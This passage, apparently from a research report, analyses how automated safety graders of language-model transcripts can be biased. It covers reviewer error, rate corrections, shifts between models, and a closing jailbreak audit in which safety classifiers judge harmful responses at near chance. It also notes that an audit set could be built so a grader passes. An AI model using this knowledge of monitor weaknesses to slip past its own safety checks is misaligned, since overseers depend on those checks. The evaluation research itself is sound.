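The analysis assumes local misspecification, meaning that the data depart from the model by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. This assumption is unrealistic, but it is useful for studying small departures because it keeps the bias and the standard error at a similar size however large the sample is.

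In this setting, any departure from the model is a sum of three parts. The first shifts both estimates by the same amount, the second can shift only the inefficient estimate, and the third shifts neither. A Hausman test uses only the difference between the estimates, so it can detect only the second part. The efficient estimate's bias comes entirely from the first part, so the test cannot detect that bias.

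This seems to contradict the ordinary use of the test, where least squares is biased and instrumental variables are not. In Sueishi's terms, both estimates in that case shift by the same amount, and then the instrumental variables estimate shifts back. The test detects the second shift, so a rejection is evidence against least squares only if the analyst already believes that the instrumental variables estimate is unbiased.

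Sueishi also simulated the problem, with 1,000 samples of 500 observations and a true effect of 1.5. When only the instrument was faulty, the least squares estimate averaged 1.500 and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, but the Hausman test rejected in every sample. An analyst who relied on the test would have switched from a good estimate to a bad one. When both estimates had the same bias, the least squares estimate averaged 1.750 and its intervals never contained the true effect. The test rejected in 5.4% of samples, about as often as it would if nothing were wrong.

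These results only partly apply to graders. A yes/no grader's estimate is not efficient, so the division into three parts does not hold exactly. A grader's bias also doesn't shrink as people read more transcripts, so enough reviews will reveal a 3-point bias if the reviewers are sound. The local setting still fairly describes a single audit of 400 transcripts, where a 3-point bias is only 2.3 standard errors. The main warning does not depend on the local setting, because the contrast is human error minus automated error at any sample size. The simulations also used fixed biases.

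Sueishi grants that the test would be informative if whatever biases the safe estimate usually biases the efficient one too. An analyst might reasonably believe this, but Sueishi points out that they cannot verify it from the data. Evaluators are in a better position than most economists because they can ask someone else to read the same transcripts.

### Why random mistakes do not cancel

Hansen's *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026) attributes disagreement among reviewers to subjectivity, inattention, burnout and changes in how people grade as they learn the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that disagreement on subjective questions such as toxicity often reflects different understandings of the text, not mistakes. A reviewer who reads the text again would probably not repeat a random error, such as a lapse of attention, but would repeat a systematic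 one, which other reviewers may make too.

Random errors in yes/no labels may not cancel, even in a large sample. Errors in numerical scores can cancel because a reviewer may score one item too high and the next too low. On any given transcript, a yes/no label can be wrong in only one direction, so mistakes on safe transcripts raise the unsafe rate and mistakes on unsafe ones lower it. If most transcripts are safe, reviewers have more chances to raise the rate than to lower it.

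Suppose reviewers mislabel a random 5% of transcripts when the true rate is 20%. They wrongly flag 5% of the safe transcripts, which adds 4 points, and miss 5% of the unsafe ones, which subtracts 1 point. They report 23%, and a perfect grader appears to understate the rate by 3 points. In general, if reviewers mislabel a share e of both kinds of transcript, the rate moves toward 50% by

e × (1 − 2 × true rate)

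Usually, the two kinds of error have different frequencies. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the general formula for human labels of correct and incorrect answers. For unsafe transcripts, let s be the share of truly unsafe transcripts that reviewers label unsafe, and a the share of truly safe ones that they label unsafe. Then

reviewers' rate = s × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

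and, solving for the true rate,

true rate = (reviewers' rate − a) / (s − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to people, and it requires estimates of s and a. Choi and colleagues point out that one human label per transcript is generally not enough to determine the true rate if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are. For example, a human rate of 16% could mean that 20% of transcripts are unsafe and reviewers miss a fifth of them, or that 12% are unsafe and reviewers wrongly flag one safe transcript in 22.

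The grader's error rates also become unreliable, because they measure its agreement with the reviewers. In the long-transcript example, the perfect grader flags 16 of the 336 transcripts that the reviewers labeled safe, so its measured specificity is 95.2% instead of 100%.

### Correcting toward a noisy benchmark

The corrected estimate has the same bias as the reviewers, since it converges to the rate they would report if they read everything. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies a similar problem in regressions that relate features of television advertisements, such as whether an ad tells a story, to outcomes. It uses 10,489 ads and 14,164 human annotations. Noise in a feature's label weakens the estimated relationship. Correcting a language model's labels with noisy human ones moves the coefficient toward the true value multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings.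 If the reliability is 0.7, the corrected coefficient will converge to 70% of the true one, however many ads people annotate.

Uncorrected coefficients from the language model's labels were sometimes closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than those from human labels, especially for the features people disagreed on most. These cases were hard to identify with standard validation metrics. Hardy's *All that Glitters* similarly found, in ratings of classroom teaching, that poor human labels can hide the quality of both the labels and the models.

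Chew and Williams simulated this problem for a simple rate. Each simulation had 50,000 items, of which about 43% were truly positive, and two error-prone coders labeled a tenth of them. They then corrected the automated labels using the coders' majority vote, with ties broken at random. In a scenario meant to be realistic, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 57% of the time, and in a harder one 43%. The average bias was small, 0.1 and 0.7 points, probably because the coders' biases differed from one simulation to the next. Evaluators have only one audit and one set of reviewers, so they can't count on such biases canceling out.

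### Are human graders better than automated ones?

The most direct comparison comes from Dev and colleagues' RAND study, which also supplied the grading times in the first section. They tested five ways of prompting automated graders, with five language models. They treated expert scores as the truth and measured the graders' average absolute error as a share of the scoring scale.

On the student essays, three administrative assistants had an average error of about 16%. GPT-4.1, given the same rubric in a single prompt, was about 3 points more accurate after adjusting for differences between individual graders. On the biology answers, three research assistants with little training in the subject had an average error of about 14%. GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

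The study also used 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had judged whether each response complied, and the researchers added up their verdicts to get a score from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 points. The study did not include a comparison with nonexperts on this benchmark.

These results suggest that a grader could realistically be better than a biased human reviewer. If evaluators hired people like the assistants in the pilot, they would be trusting the less accurate of the two. But the evidence is limited. Each pilot had three people, and by the researchers' power calculation, the essay study could reliably detect only differences larger than the one it found. Average absolute error also ignores direction, so it doesn't show which grader would give a more biased estimate of a rate.

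Expert scores may also be wrong. Dev and colleagues warn against treating human labels as a gold standard and suggest that incorrect labels and ambiguous questions may limit how much further measured errors can fall. If the experts and GPT-4.1 share some errors, the model will look more accurate than it is.

### Checks on the reviewers

Hansen proposes doing without human labels. A language model writes new passages from the assigned label and a broad description of the text. If these resemble the original closely enough, the label counts as valid. In a trial on five financial texts, labels for positive, neutral or negative sentiment passed every time, while labels for clear or vague writing failed on three of the five. This would probably be a weak check on safety grades, because the label "unsafe" gives little information about the contents of a long transcript. The method also shares a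 blind spot with the Hausman test. Hansen acknowledges that an incorrect label can pass if the labeling and writing steps make exactly opposite errors.

#### Independent reviewers

Several people can grade each transcript and take a majority vote. If three reviewers each independently mislabel a random 5% of transcripts, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%. When the true unsafe rate is 20%, this reduces the overestimate from 3 percentage points to 0.4. Three reviewers who independently miss a fifth of unsafe transcripts would miss about a tenth by majority vote. But if a fifth of the unsafe acts are so well hidden that every reviewer misses them, the majority vote will miss them too. Majority votes failed in Chew and Williams's simulations because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult items.

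Comparing the lists of two independent reviewers can also help estimate how many unsafe transcripts both missed. Suppose each finds 64 unsafe transcripts, with no false alarms, and 51 are on both lists. The second reviewer found about 80% of the first reviewer's 64, so each list probably contains about 80% of all the unsafe transcripts, which puts the total at about 80. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. However, if both reviewers miss the same transcripts, their lists are identical and the estimate of missed transcripts is zero.

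Reviewers should not see the automated grade before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 350 people made 7,000 annotations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people often adopted them and felt more confident. Using these labels to evaluate language models significantly raised the models' measured performance. In a safety audit, reviewers who adopted the automated grades would push the contrast toward zero.

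Telling reviewers to work alone may not be enough. Hansen cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks. Graders in Dev and colleagues' pilot were free to use AI tools, and the researchers included no attention checks or items with known answers, according to the appendix.

#### Planted transcripts

Evaluators can measure s and a directly by mixing in transcripts whose correct labels they already know, such as ones made by instructing a model to carry out a specific unsafe act. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted unsafe transcripts and flag no planted safe ones, Choi and colleagues' formula corrects the reviewers' 16% to 0.16/0.8, or 20%, which removes the 4-point gap between them and the perfect grader.

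The correction raises the standard error of the gap from 1.0 to about 1.5 points. Uncertainty about s alone contributes 1 point, which can be reduced only by reading more planted transcripts, not more ordinary ones.

Planted transcripts also have to be as difficult as real ones. If reviewers catch 95% of the planted acts but only 80% of the real ones, the correction raises 16% to only 16.8%. Artificial flaws are often easier to spot, as Mohl and colleagues found with their automated scanners. Planting also does not help with borderline cases, because they have no agreed answer.

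#### Adjudication

In adjudication, a more expert reader settles doubtful cases, usually only those where the reviewers and the grader disagree. This works well if their errors are independent. If the reviewers and the grader each independently miss 16 of 80 unsafe transcripts, they will disagree on about 26, and an adjudicator who reads those will bring the count of unsafe transcripts to about 77. But if both miss the same 16, there are no disagreements to send, and the count stays at 64.

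Chew and Williams therefore recommend that transcripts on which the graders agree also have some known chance of being adjudicated, even if disagreements have a higher one. In the example with shared errors, both graders label 336 transcripts safe. If the adjudicator reads a random quarter of these, or 84, about 4 will turn out to be unsafe. Each represents four transcripts, so the estimate is that the graders missed 16. This is rough, since the estimated unsafe rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, but the chance of finding none of the 16 is only about 1%. This seems the best choice for evaluators who can add only one check, because it uses real transcripts and can reveal errors that all the graders share.

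The ordinary human grades remain useful even if an adjudicator reads only some of the transcripts. Chew and Williams use these grades to predict the adjudicator's verdicts, then correct the predictions with the available verdicts, weighting each by the inverse of that item's chance of adjudication. When the ordinary grades were informative, this method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using adjudicated labels alone.

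The adjudicator's labels then have to meet the consistency condition instead of the reviewers' labels. Chew and Williams tested this with an adjudicator who was wrong on about 5% of items, and more often on some kinds of items than on others. In a regression using those labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient 78% of the time, down from 94%.

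## When unsafe responses become rarer or more common

An audit measures a grader's bias on one set of transcripts. The bias may be different on the next set, even if the reviewers are reliable and nobody has changed the grader. The null hypothesis of no bias can become true or false just because the tested model behaves unsafely more or less often.

As the first section showed, the bias is the false alarms minus the misses, both as shares of all transcripts:

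bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

As θ falls, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The table shows this for the running example's grader, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93.75%. The last column is the approximate chance that a paired test on 400 random transcripts rejects the null of no bias.

| True unsafe rate | Rate the grader reports | Bias (points) | Chance of rejection |
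|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.9% | +5.9 | Over 99% |
| 10% | 14.6% | +4.6 | 95% |
| 20% | 23.0% | +3.0 | 63% |
| 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 | 5% |
| 50% | 48.1% | −1.9 | 26% |
| 80% | 73.2% | −6.8 | Over 99% |

The bias is zero when false alarms and misses are equally common, which happens at an unsafe rate of

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For this grader that is 0.0625/0.1625, or 38.5%. At that rate it mislabels about one transcript in 13, but half of its errors are false positives and half are false negatives, so an audit would find no bias however many transcripts people read. An audit of 400 transcripts would also pass the grader more often than not if the true rate were anywhere between about 23% and 56%.

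Every grader that makes both kinds of error has a break-even rate like this. It is 50% if sensitivity and specificity are equal. It is 75% for the judge that Lee and colleagues use as their main example, which accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A grader overestimates the rate of whatever it is counting when the true rate is below break-even, and underestimates it when the true rate is above.

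Chen and colleagues found a real judge whose errors happened to cancel in one comparison but not in another. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, and had GPT-5.2 predict the choices. When Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence intervals from GPT-5.2's uncorrected labels contained the true win rate almost every time. When Claude Opus 4 faced Qwen3-235B, they never did. Someone who had checked only the first comparison would have had no reason to doubt the judge. The change in the win rate was probably not the main cause, because the true win rates were similar (49.6% and 45.1%) and the judge's error rates also appeared to differ between the two comparisons.

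### Enriched audits and safer models

In safety work, the unsafe rate in the audit is often much higher than the rate where evaluators later use the grader, partly because people build audit sets to contain plenty of unsafe responses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes an evenly balanced set as ideal for measuring a judge's performance, but notes that safety violations are rare and costly to collect. On a balanced set, the example's grader would understate the unsafe rate by 1.9 points, which an audit of 400 transcripts would probably miss. On a model that is unsafe 2% of the time, the same grader would report almost four times the true rate.

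Whoever builds the audit set decides how many unsafe transcripts it contains. If they knew the grader's error rates, they could make the grader pass by choosing a proportion of unsafe transcripts close to the break-even rate.

The other reason is that developers try to make their models safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 and a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By OpenAI's automated grading, the share of responses that fell short of the desired behavior dropped from 73% to 8%. If those were the true rates, the example's grader would report 67% and 13%. It would understate the first rate by almost 6 points and overstate the second by 5, making a ninefold reduction look fivefold.

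OpenAI adds that it selected these conversations adversarially, to make bad responses likely, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Ordinary use is therefore a third setting, with a lower rate of unsafe responses. An audit on the difficult conversations would not measure the grader's bias in ordinary use.

Collot and colleagues show that a grader shrinks the difference between two models by a constant factor, Youden's J:

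J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. The example's grader has a J of 0.8375, so a fall from 20% to 2% appears as a fall of 15 points instead of 18. The distortion is not large in absolute terms, but it is serious in relative terms because a tenfold improvement looks less than threefold. The expected reported rate also can't fall below 6.25%, the grader's false-alarm rate, even if the model becomes perfectly safe.

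Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or equivalently by the average of sensitivity and specificity. This makes sense for ranking models, but it can favor a more biased judge. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), but it flags 19.6% of the responses, while judge B flags 11.6%. Judge A would be unbiased at a violation rate of about 38%, and judge B at about 15%. The two judges are almost equally useful for the corrected estimates described earlier, because both judges' labels have a correlation of about 0.43 with the true labels.

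### What has to stay the same

Correcting the grader's estimate with an old audit may not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues compare five estimates by what each assumes stays the same between the audit and later use. The table applies them to the running example. The audit was done on a model with an unsafe rate of 20%, and the evaluators now use the grader on a new model with a true rate of 2%, without new human reviews.

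| Estimate | What it needs | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated estimate, uncorrected | No bias on the new transcripts | 7.9% |
| Human-only estimate from the old audit | Same unsafe rate | 20.0% |
| Corrected estimate, with the old gap | Same average gap between human and automated grades | 4.9% |
| Conditional calibration | Same share of unsafe transcripts among those flagged, and among those not flagged | 8.6% |
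| Rogan–Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 2.0% |

The corrected estimate subtracts the old bias of 3 points from 7.9%, but the bias has grown to 5.9 points. Conditional calibration does worse than no correction because it applies the audit's figure of 78.3% for the share of flagged transcripts that are unsafe, and on the safer model that share is only 23%. The grader still catches 90% of the safer model's unsafe transcripts, but there are so few of them that most of the transcripts it flags are false alarms.

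For yes/no grades, the tuned estimate from the earlier comparison of paired grades gives the same 8.6%. It was the most precise estimate when the audit sample came from the transcripts under evaluation, but here the low weight that made it precise biases the estimate. The automated rate has fallen by 15.1 points since the audit, and the tuned estimate multiplies this fall by 0.76. Because the grader shrinks differences between models, evaluators should instead divide the fall by J, or multiply it by 1.19, which gives the correct 18 points. Fiedler proves more generally that if evaluators reuse one model's audit for another and choose the weight that removes the bias, they get the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

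For the new model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.07925 − 0.0625)/0.8375, or 2%. The numerator subtracts the grader's false-alarm rate from the rate it reports, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage. The adjustment can also raise the reported rate. In Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, a language model labeled 56.4% of about 4,000 job-matching records positive. Based on about 100 human reviews, its estimated sensitivity was 73.5% and its estimated specificity was 77.8%, which implies a break-even rate of 46%. The reported rate was above that, so the adjustment raised it to 66.6%.

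Lee and colleagues tested the five estimates in a simulation with the judge from their main example. The true share of correct answers was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the human-labeled data. Each of the 10,000 runs used 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased across the whole range. From these settings, we can calculate that at either end of the range, the corrected and uncorrected estimates are both off by 10 points and the old human-only estimate is off by 25.

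The simulation confirms the algebra. But it held the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it can't show whether a real grader's would stay fixed when the tested model changes.

The same assumption lets evaluators test for bias at an unsafe rate other than the audit's, by putting the audit's sensitivity and specificity into the bias formula with the new rate. At a rate of 2%, the example's 400 reviews give an estimated bias of 5.9 points with a standard error of 1.3. That estimate is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.3 at the audit's own rate. Evaluators who expect rates between 1% and 10% could check the bias across that range before they use the grader.

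### How precise the adjustment is

The adjusted estimate of 2% is correct on average but very uncertain. Let p be the automated rate, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of unsafe and safe transcripts in the audit. Lee and colleagues give the variance, here in terms of unsafe transcripts, as

[p(1 − p)/N + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀] / J²

With 10,000 new transcripts and an audit of 80 unsafe and 320 safe transcripts, the adjusted rate of 2% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 95% interval is 2% plus or minus about 3 points. About 96% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 20 false alarms among the 320 safe transcripts. If the reviewers had found 26 false alarms, the adjusted rate would have been −0.2%.

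Raising the share of unsafe transcripts in the audit widens the margin of error. With 200 unsafe and 200 safe transcripts, it would grow to 4 points. Evaluators who expect a low unsafe rate should mostly review safe transcripts, because the grader's sensitivity hardly affects the result when the rate is low. They would need about 5,400 safe transcripts to reduce the margin to 1 point.

Fresh human reviews would be far more efficient than the adjustment. A human-only estimate from 75 random transcripts of the new model would have the same standard error as the adjusted estimate. That sample would probably contain only one or two unsafe responses, so the evaluators would want more. Reviewing 400 transcripts would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. The adjustment is mainly useful when nobody can review the new model's transcripts, or when many evaluations share one large audit.

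Lee and colleagues similarly compare an adjusted estimate with human-only grading, using the same number of human labels and unlimited automated grades. By their condition, the adjusted estimate from the example's grader would be more precise than human grades alone if the unsafe rate were between about 10% and 86%, and less precise outside that range.

On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges tested met the condition at any win rate, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of response comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Meeting the condition therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and people's preferences between chatbots may be harder to predict than their verdicts on clearly unsafe responses. This result concerns only precision and does not mean that the adjustment failed to remove bias.

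The extra noise can outweigh the benefit when the original bias is small. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showing that the adjusted estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. If the new model's unsafe rate were 30%, the example's grader would typically be off by about 1.5 points without the adjustment and 1.7 points with it. Lee and colleagues saw this when ranking six chatbots. The adjustment helped with two of the judges, but with GPT-4.1 the raw labels gave the correct order in 86% of trials and the adjusted labels in 46%. When they used 40% of the data for human labels instead of 10%, the adjusted estimates did better (75% against 61%).

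### Weak graders and impossible rates

Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the inputs, so the adjustment works badly for weak graders. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100. Tuned estimates from the same labels had intervals of 27 to 30 points. The classifier at Indeed was better and had about twice as many labels, but the 95% interval still ran from 47.9% to 85.3%.

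Differences between two adjusted rates are even noisier. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adjusted both arms of an experiment separately and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference. The method's treatment of sensitivity is worth copying. If a grader missed nothing in the audit, the calculation still allows for some uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity instead of treating it as exactly 100%.

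With few labels, the adjusted rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four adjusted rates for that dataset were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the adjusted rate to zero whenever the raw rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, which was 3.2%. In the running example, this would happen about one time in nine, and a safety report would then give an unsafe rate of 0% for a model that is unsafe 2% of the time. Evaluators who truncate the estimate this way should also report the upper end of its interval.

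A grader with low sensitivity can also make the true rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-facing agents. In one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so no adjustment could recover the true rate from its output. If such a judge flags one conversation in ten, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The paper presents these figures as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity for types of defect, not for individual turns of a conversation.

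A statistical model can reduce some of the noise by limiting the range of the estimated error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, restricting the last two to ranges that the human-labeled data make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. But they assume that the human-labeled and automatically labeled responses come from the same model. To reuse an old audit, evaluators would have to let the two sets have different failure rates.

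### Fixed sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan–Gladen adjustment allows the unsafe rate to change but requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt, but they acknowledge that differences in the length or style of responses could violate it.

When unsafe responses are rare, even a small change in the grader's specificity can cause a large relative error in the adjusted unsafe rate. Suppose the grader's specificity on the new model is 92% instead of 93.75%. The grader would then report an unsafe rate of 9.6%, and an adjustment that still used the old specificity would give 4% instead of 2%. If the specificity had risen to 95%, the adjusted rate would be 0.5%. More automated grades would not reveal either error, because a change in specificity and a change in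 the unsafe rate can produce the same reported rate.

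## When the responses themselves change

A grader's sensitivity and specificity are averages over the transcripts in its audit. Suppose it catches nearly every unsafe act in short conversations but misses half of those in long agent transcripts. If the next model produces longer transcripts, the grader's average sensitivity will fall, even though it grades any given transcript exactly as before. An unfamiliar writing style, a new subject or unusual prompts can have the same effect. A new version of the grader changes the error rates directly.

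Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite a large effect of this kind from an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing records with expert labels. Three automated judges recognized 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third of the records, but only 18–48% among the longest. When the analysts used error rates measured on some agents to adjust another agent's success rate, the result was off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

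They also derive the bias that remains when the Rogan–Gladen adjustment uses error rates from an old audit. In terms of unsafe transcripts, it is

[θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / old J

Suppose the running example's grader is applied to a new model whose unsafe rate is also 20%, but the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. It now reports 15%. The Rogan–Gladen adjustment, using the old error rates, turns this into 10.4%, and subtracting the old 3-point gap gives 12%. Both corrections move the estimate further from 20%, because the grader overstated the unsafe rate in the old audit and now understates it.

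A bigger audit of the old model would not help. On a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues made the adjustment with the exact average error rates from the old transcripts. The results were still off by up to 24.5 points, and in 250 runs they never ranked the agents correctly. When people reviewed a random sample of each agent's own transcripts, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

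An old audit could still be useful if the grader's errors depended only on features that evaluators can see, such as length, type of task and number of tool calls. Evaluators could then measure the error rate for each type of transcript and apply those rates to the new mix. But this takes a lot of labels. With 48 types, 600 old labels gave usable error rates for types that made up only 21% of the new transcripts, and 4,800 labels covered 80%. The larger set of labels reduced the average error of the adjusted rate from 18.8 to 7.7 points. Fresh reviews of a random 12% of the new transcripts kept the average error at about 2 points.

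Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same grader is not a reliable fix either. It reduces errors on transcripts that the grader usually gets right but increases them on transcripts that it usually gets wrong.

### A separate test for each group

Fresh reviews can also show whether the bias differs between models or subjects. Suppose that 200 of the 400 reviewed transcripts in the running example came from model A and 200 from model B. The reviewers label 40 of each model's transcripts unsafe, so the models look equally safe.

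| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate according to reviewers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged only by the reviewers | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Flagged only by the grader | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Rate according to the grader | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Bias (points) | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.95 | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| Test statistic | 9.42 | 0 | 5.21 |

The 3-point bias in the pooled data does not describe either model. For model A, an unbiased grader would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 2 only about 0.4% of the time. The grader shows no sign of bias on model B.

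To test all the groups together, the analyst calculates the paired contrast q for each one, divides its square by its variance and adds up the results:

X² = q₁²/V(q₁) + q₂²/V(q₂) + … + q_G²/V(q_G)

This is Hausman's matrix formula when the groups' errors are independent, so all the covariances are zero. If the grader is unbiased in every group, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with G degrees of freedom, where G is the number of groups. Here X² is 9.42 with two degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 5.99, and the p-value is 0.009.

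A rejection means the grader is biased in at least one group. Testing whether the bias differs between groups is a separate step, which for two models only requires comparing the two biases. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of 2.6, which gives a p-value of 0.022.

This difference matters most when evaluators rank models, because subtracting one model's rate from another's removes only the bias they share. If each model receives 5,000 of the 10,000 automated grades, the grader's rates of 26% for A and 20% for B differ by about seven standard errors, so a reader would be almost certain that B is safer. If the grader had overstated both rates by 6 points, both would have been 26% and the comparison would have been fair.

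Subtracting the pooled bias of 3 points from both rates gives 23% and 17%, so the false gap remains. Each model needs its own correction, which brings both rates to 20%. The corrected difference of zero has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so one model could still be as much as 5 points safer than the other.

A bias that varies between models can also reverse their ranking. Ameur and colleagues show that this happens when the difference in bias is larger than the true difference and in the opposite direction. If 16% of model A's responses were unsafe and 20% of model B's were, a grader that overstated A's rate by 6 points more than B's would make A look 2 points less safe than B.

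As the previous section showed, a grader's bias depends on the unsafe rate even when its error rates are fixed. A difference in bias therefore does not prove that the error rates have changed. In this example the two models have the same unsafe rate, so the difference must come from the error rates. The grader's estimated specificity is 91% for model A and 96% for model B.

The pooled test can miss large biases. If the grader had 14 false alarms and 2 misses on one model, and 2 false alarms and 14 misses on the other, the pooled gap would be zero, but the joint statistic would be 18.8.

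An evaluator who tests ten harm categories separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of rejecting at least one even if the grader is unbiased in all of them. The joint test keeps this chance at 5%, but it is less sensitive to a bias in a single category. If one category had model A's statistic of 9.42 and the other nine contributed 1 each, their average under pure chance, the total would be 18.4, barely above the threshold of 18.3 for ten groups. Dividing the 5% level among the ten categories would work better here, because 9.42 is well above the resulting threshold of 7.88 for each category. Evaluators should choose both the groups and the test in advance.

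The number of reviews is a bigger obstacle. Detecting a 3-point bias takes about 610 reviews per category, so ten categories would need about 6,100.

The groups' errors are also not independent if all the models answered the same prompts, so the analyst needs the full matrix formula, with covariances estimated from the shared prompts. Related tasks cause a similar problem. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems attempted 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped them by repository.

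### Hallucination labels as a worked case

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to run the group test on real graders. Three small language models answered the same 300 general-knowledge questions, and a person labeled each of the 900 answers as hallucinated or not. A second person labeled 300 of the answers and mostly agreed with the first.

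Seven language models then graded the answers with different prompts. With one prompt, they judged, in effect, whether the short reference answer supported everything in the answer. With another, they used the human annotators' criterion, which was whether the answer contradicted the reference or made a false claim. The table gives the bias for each answering model, in percentage points, for two of the graders. The joint statistics, calculated from the reported error counts, treat the three groups as independent, which is only roughly right because the questions were the same.

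| Grader | Criterion in the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Joint statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Supported by the reference | +36.3 | +41.3 | +48.0 | 639 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factually correct | +2.3 | −0.3 | +7.7 | 11.1 | 0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Supported by the reference | +3.7 | +6.7 | +3.3 | 15.9 | 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factually correct | −0.3 | −2.3 | +1.3 | 1.9 | 0.60 |

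Changing the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's bias by 34 to 42 points, so an audit with one prompt is weak evidence of the same model's bias with another. Changing the grader model had almost as large an effect. Human reviewers labeled 51% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 99% and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 54%.

With the better prompt, GPT-5.4 would pass an audit on Gemma-2-9B's answers but fail one on Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B hallucinated 13 points more often than Gemma-2-9B according to the human labels, and 21 points more often according to GPT-5.4's labels.

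The study partly explains why graders can treat models so differently. A correct answer may add true details that are missing from the reference, and a grader that looks for support will count those details as hallucinations. When the researchers removed such additions from answers graded with the first prompt, the grader wrongly flagged 23.2% of correct answers, down from 52.9%. A verbose model therefore gets a worse score than an equally accurate terse one.

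A weak grader can reverse the ranking of the models. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B as a grader gave hallucination rates of 22% for Gemma-2-9B, 21% for Llama-3-8B and 13% for Mistral-7B, while human review gave 38%, 45% and 51%. The grader missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers.

### The jailbreak audit and its "coin flip"

The most pessimistic evidence about safety graders comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit that compares 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four automated graders. The graders judged how four open models responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks applied five kinds of attack to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

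The researchers describe three kinds of shift. Attacks can distort a response's text so that it no longer resembles the harmful responses in the grader's training data. Different models also write in different styles. Finally, some subjects are harder to judge than others, since subtle propaganda is less obvious than explicit violence.

On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the graders were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A different flagging threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the grader JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending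 on the attack.

These figures apply only to responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in the set. If graders tend to make the same mistakes, this selection makes all of them look less accurate than they would on unselected responses.

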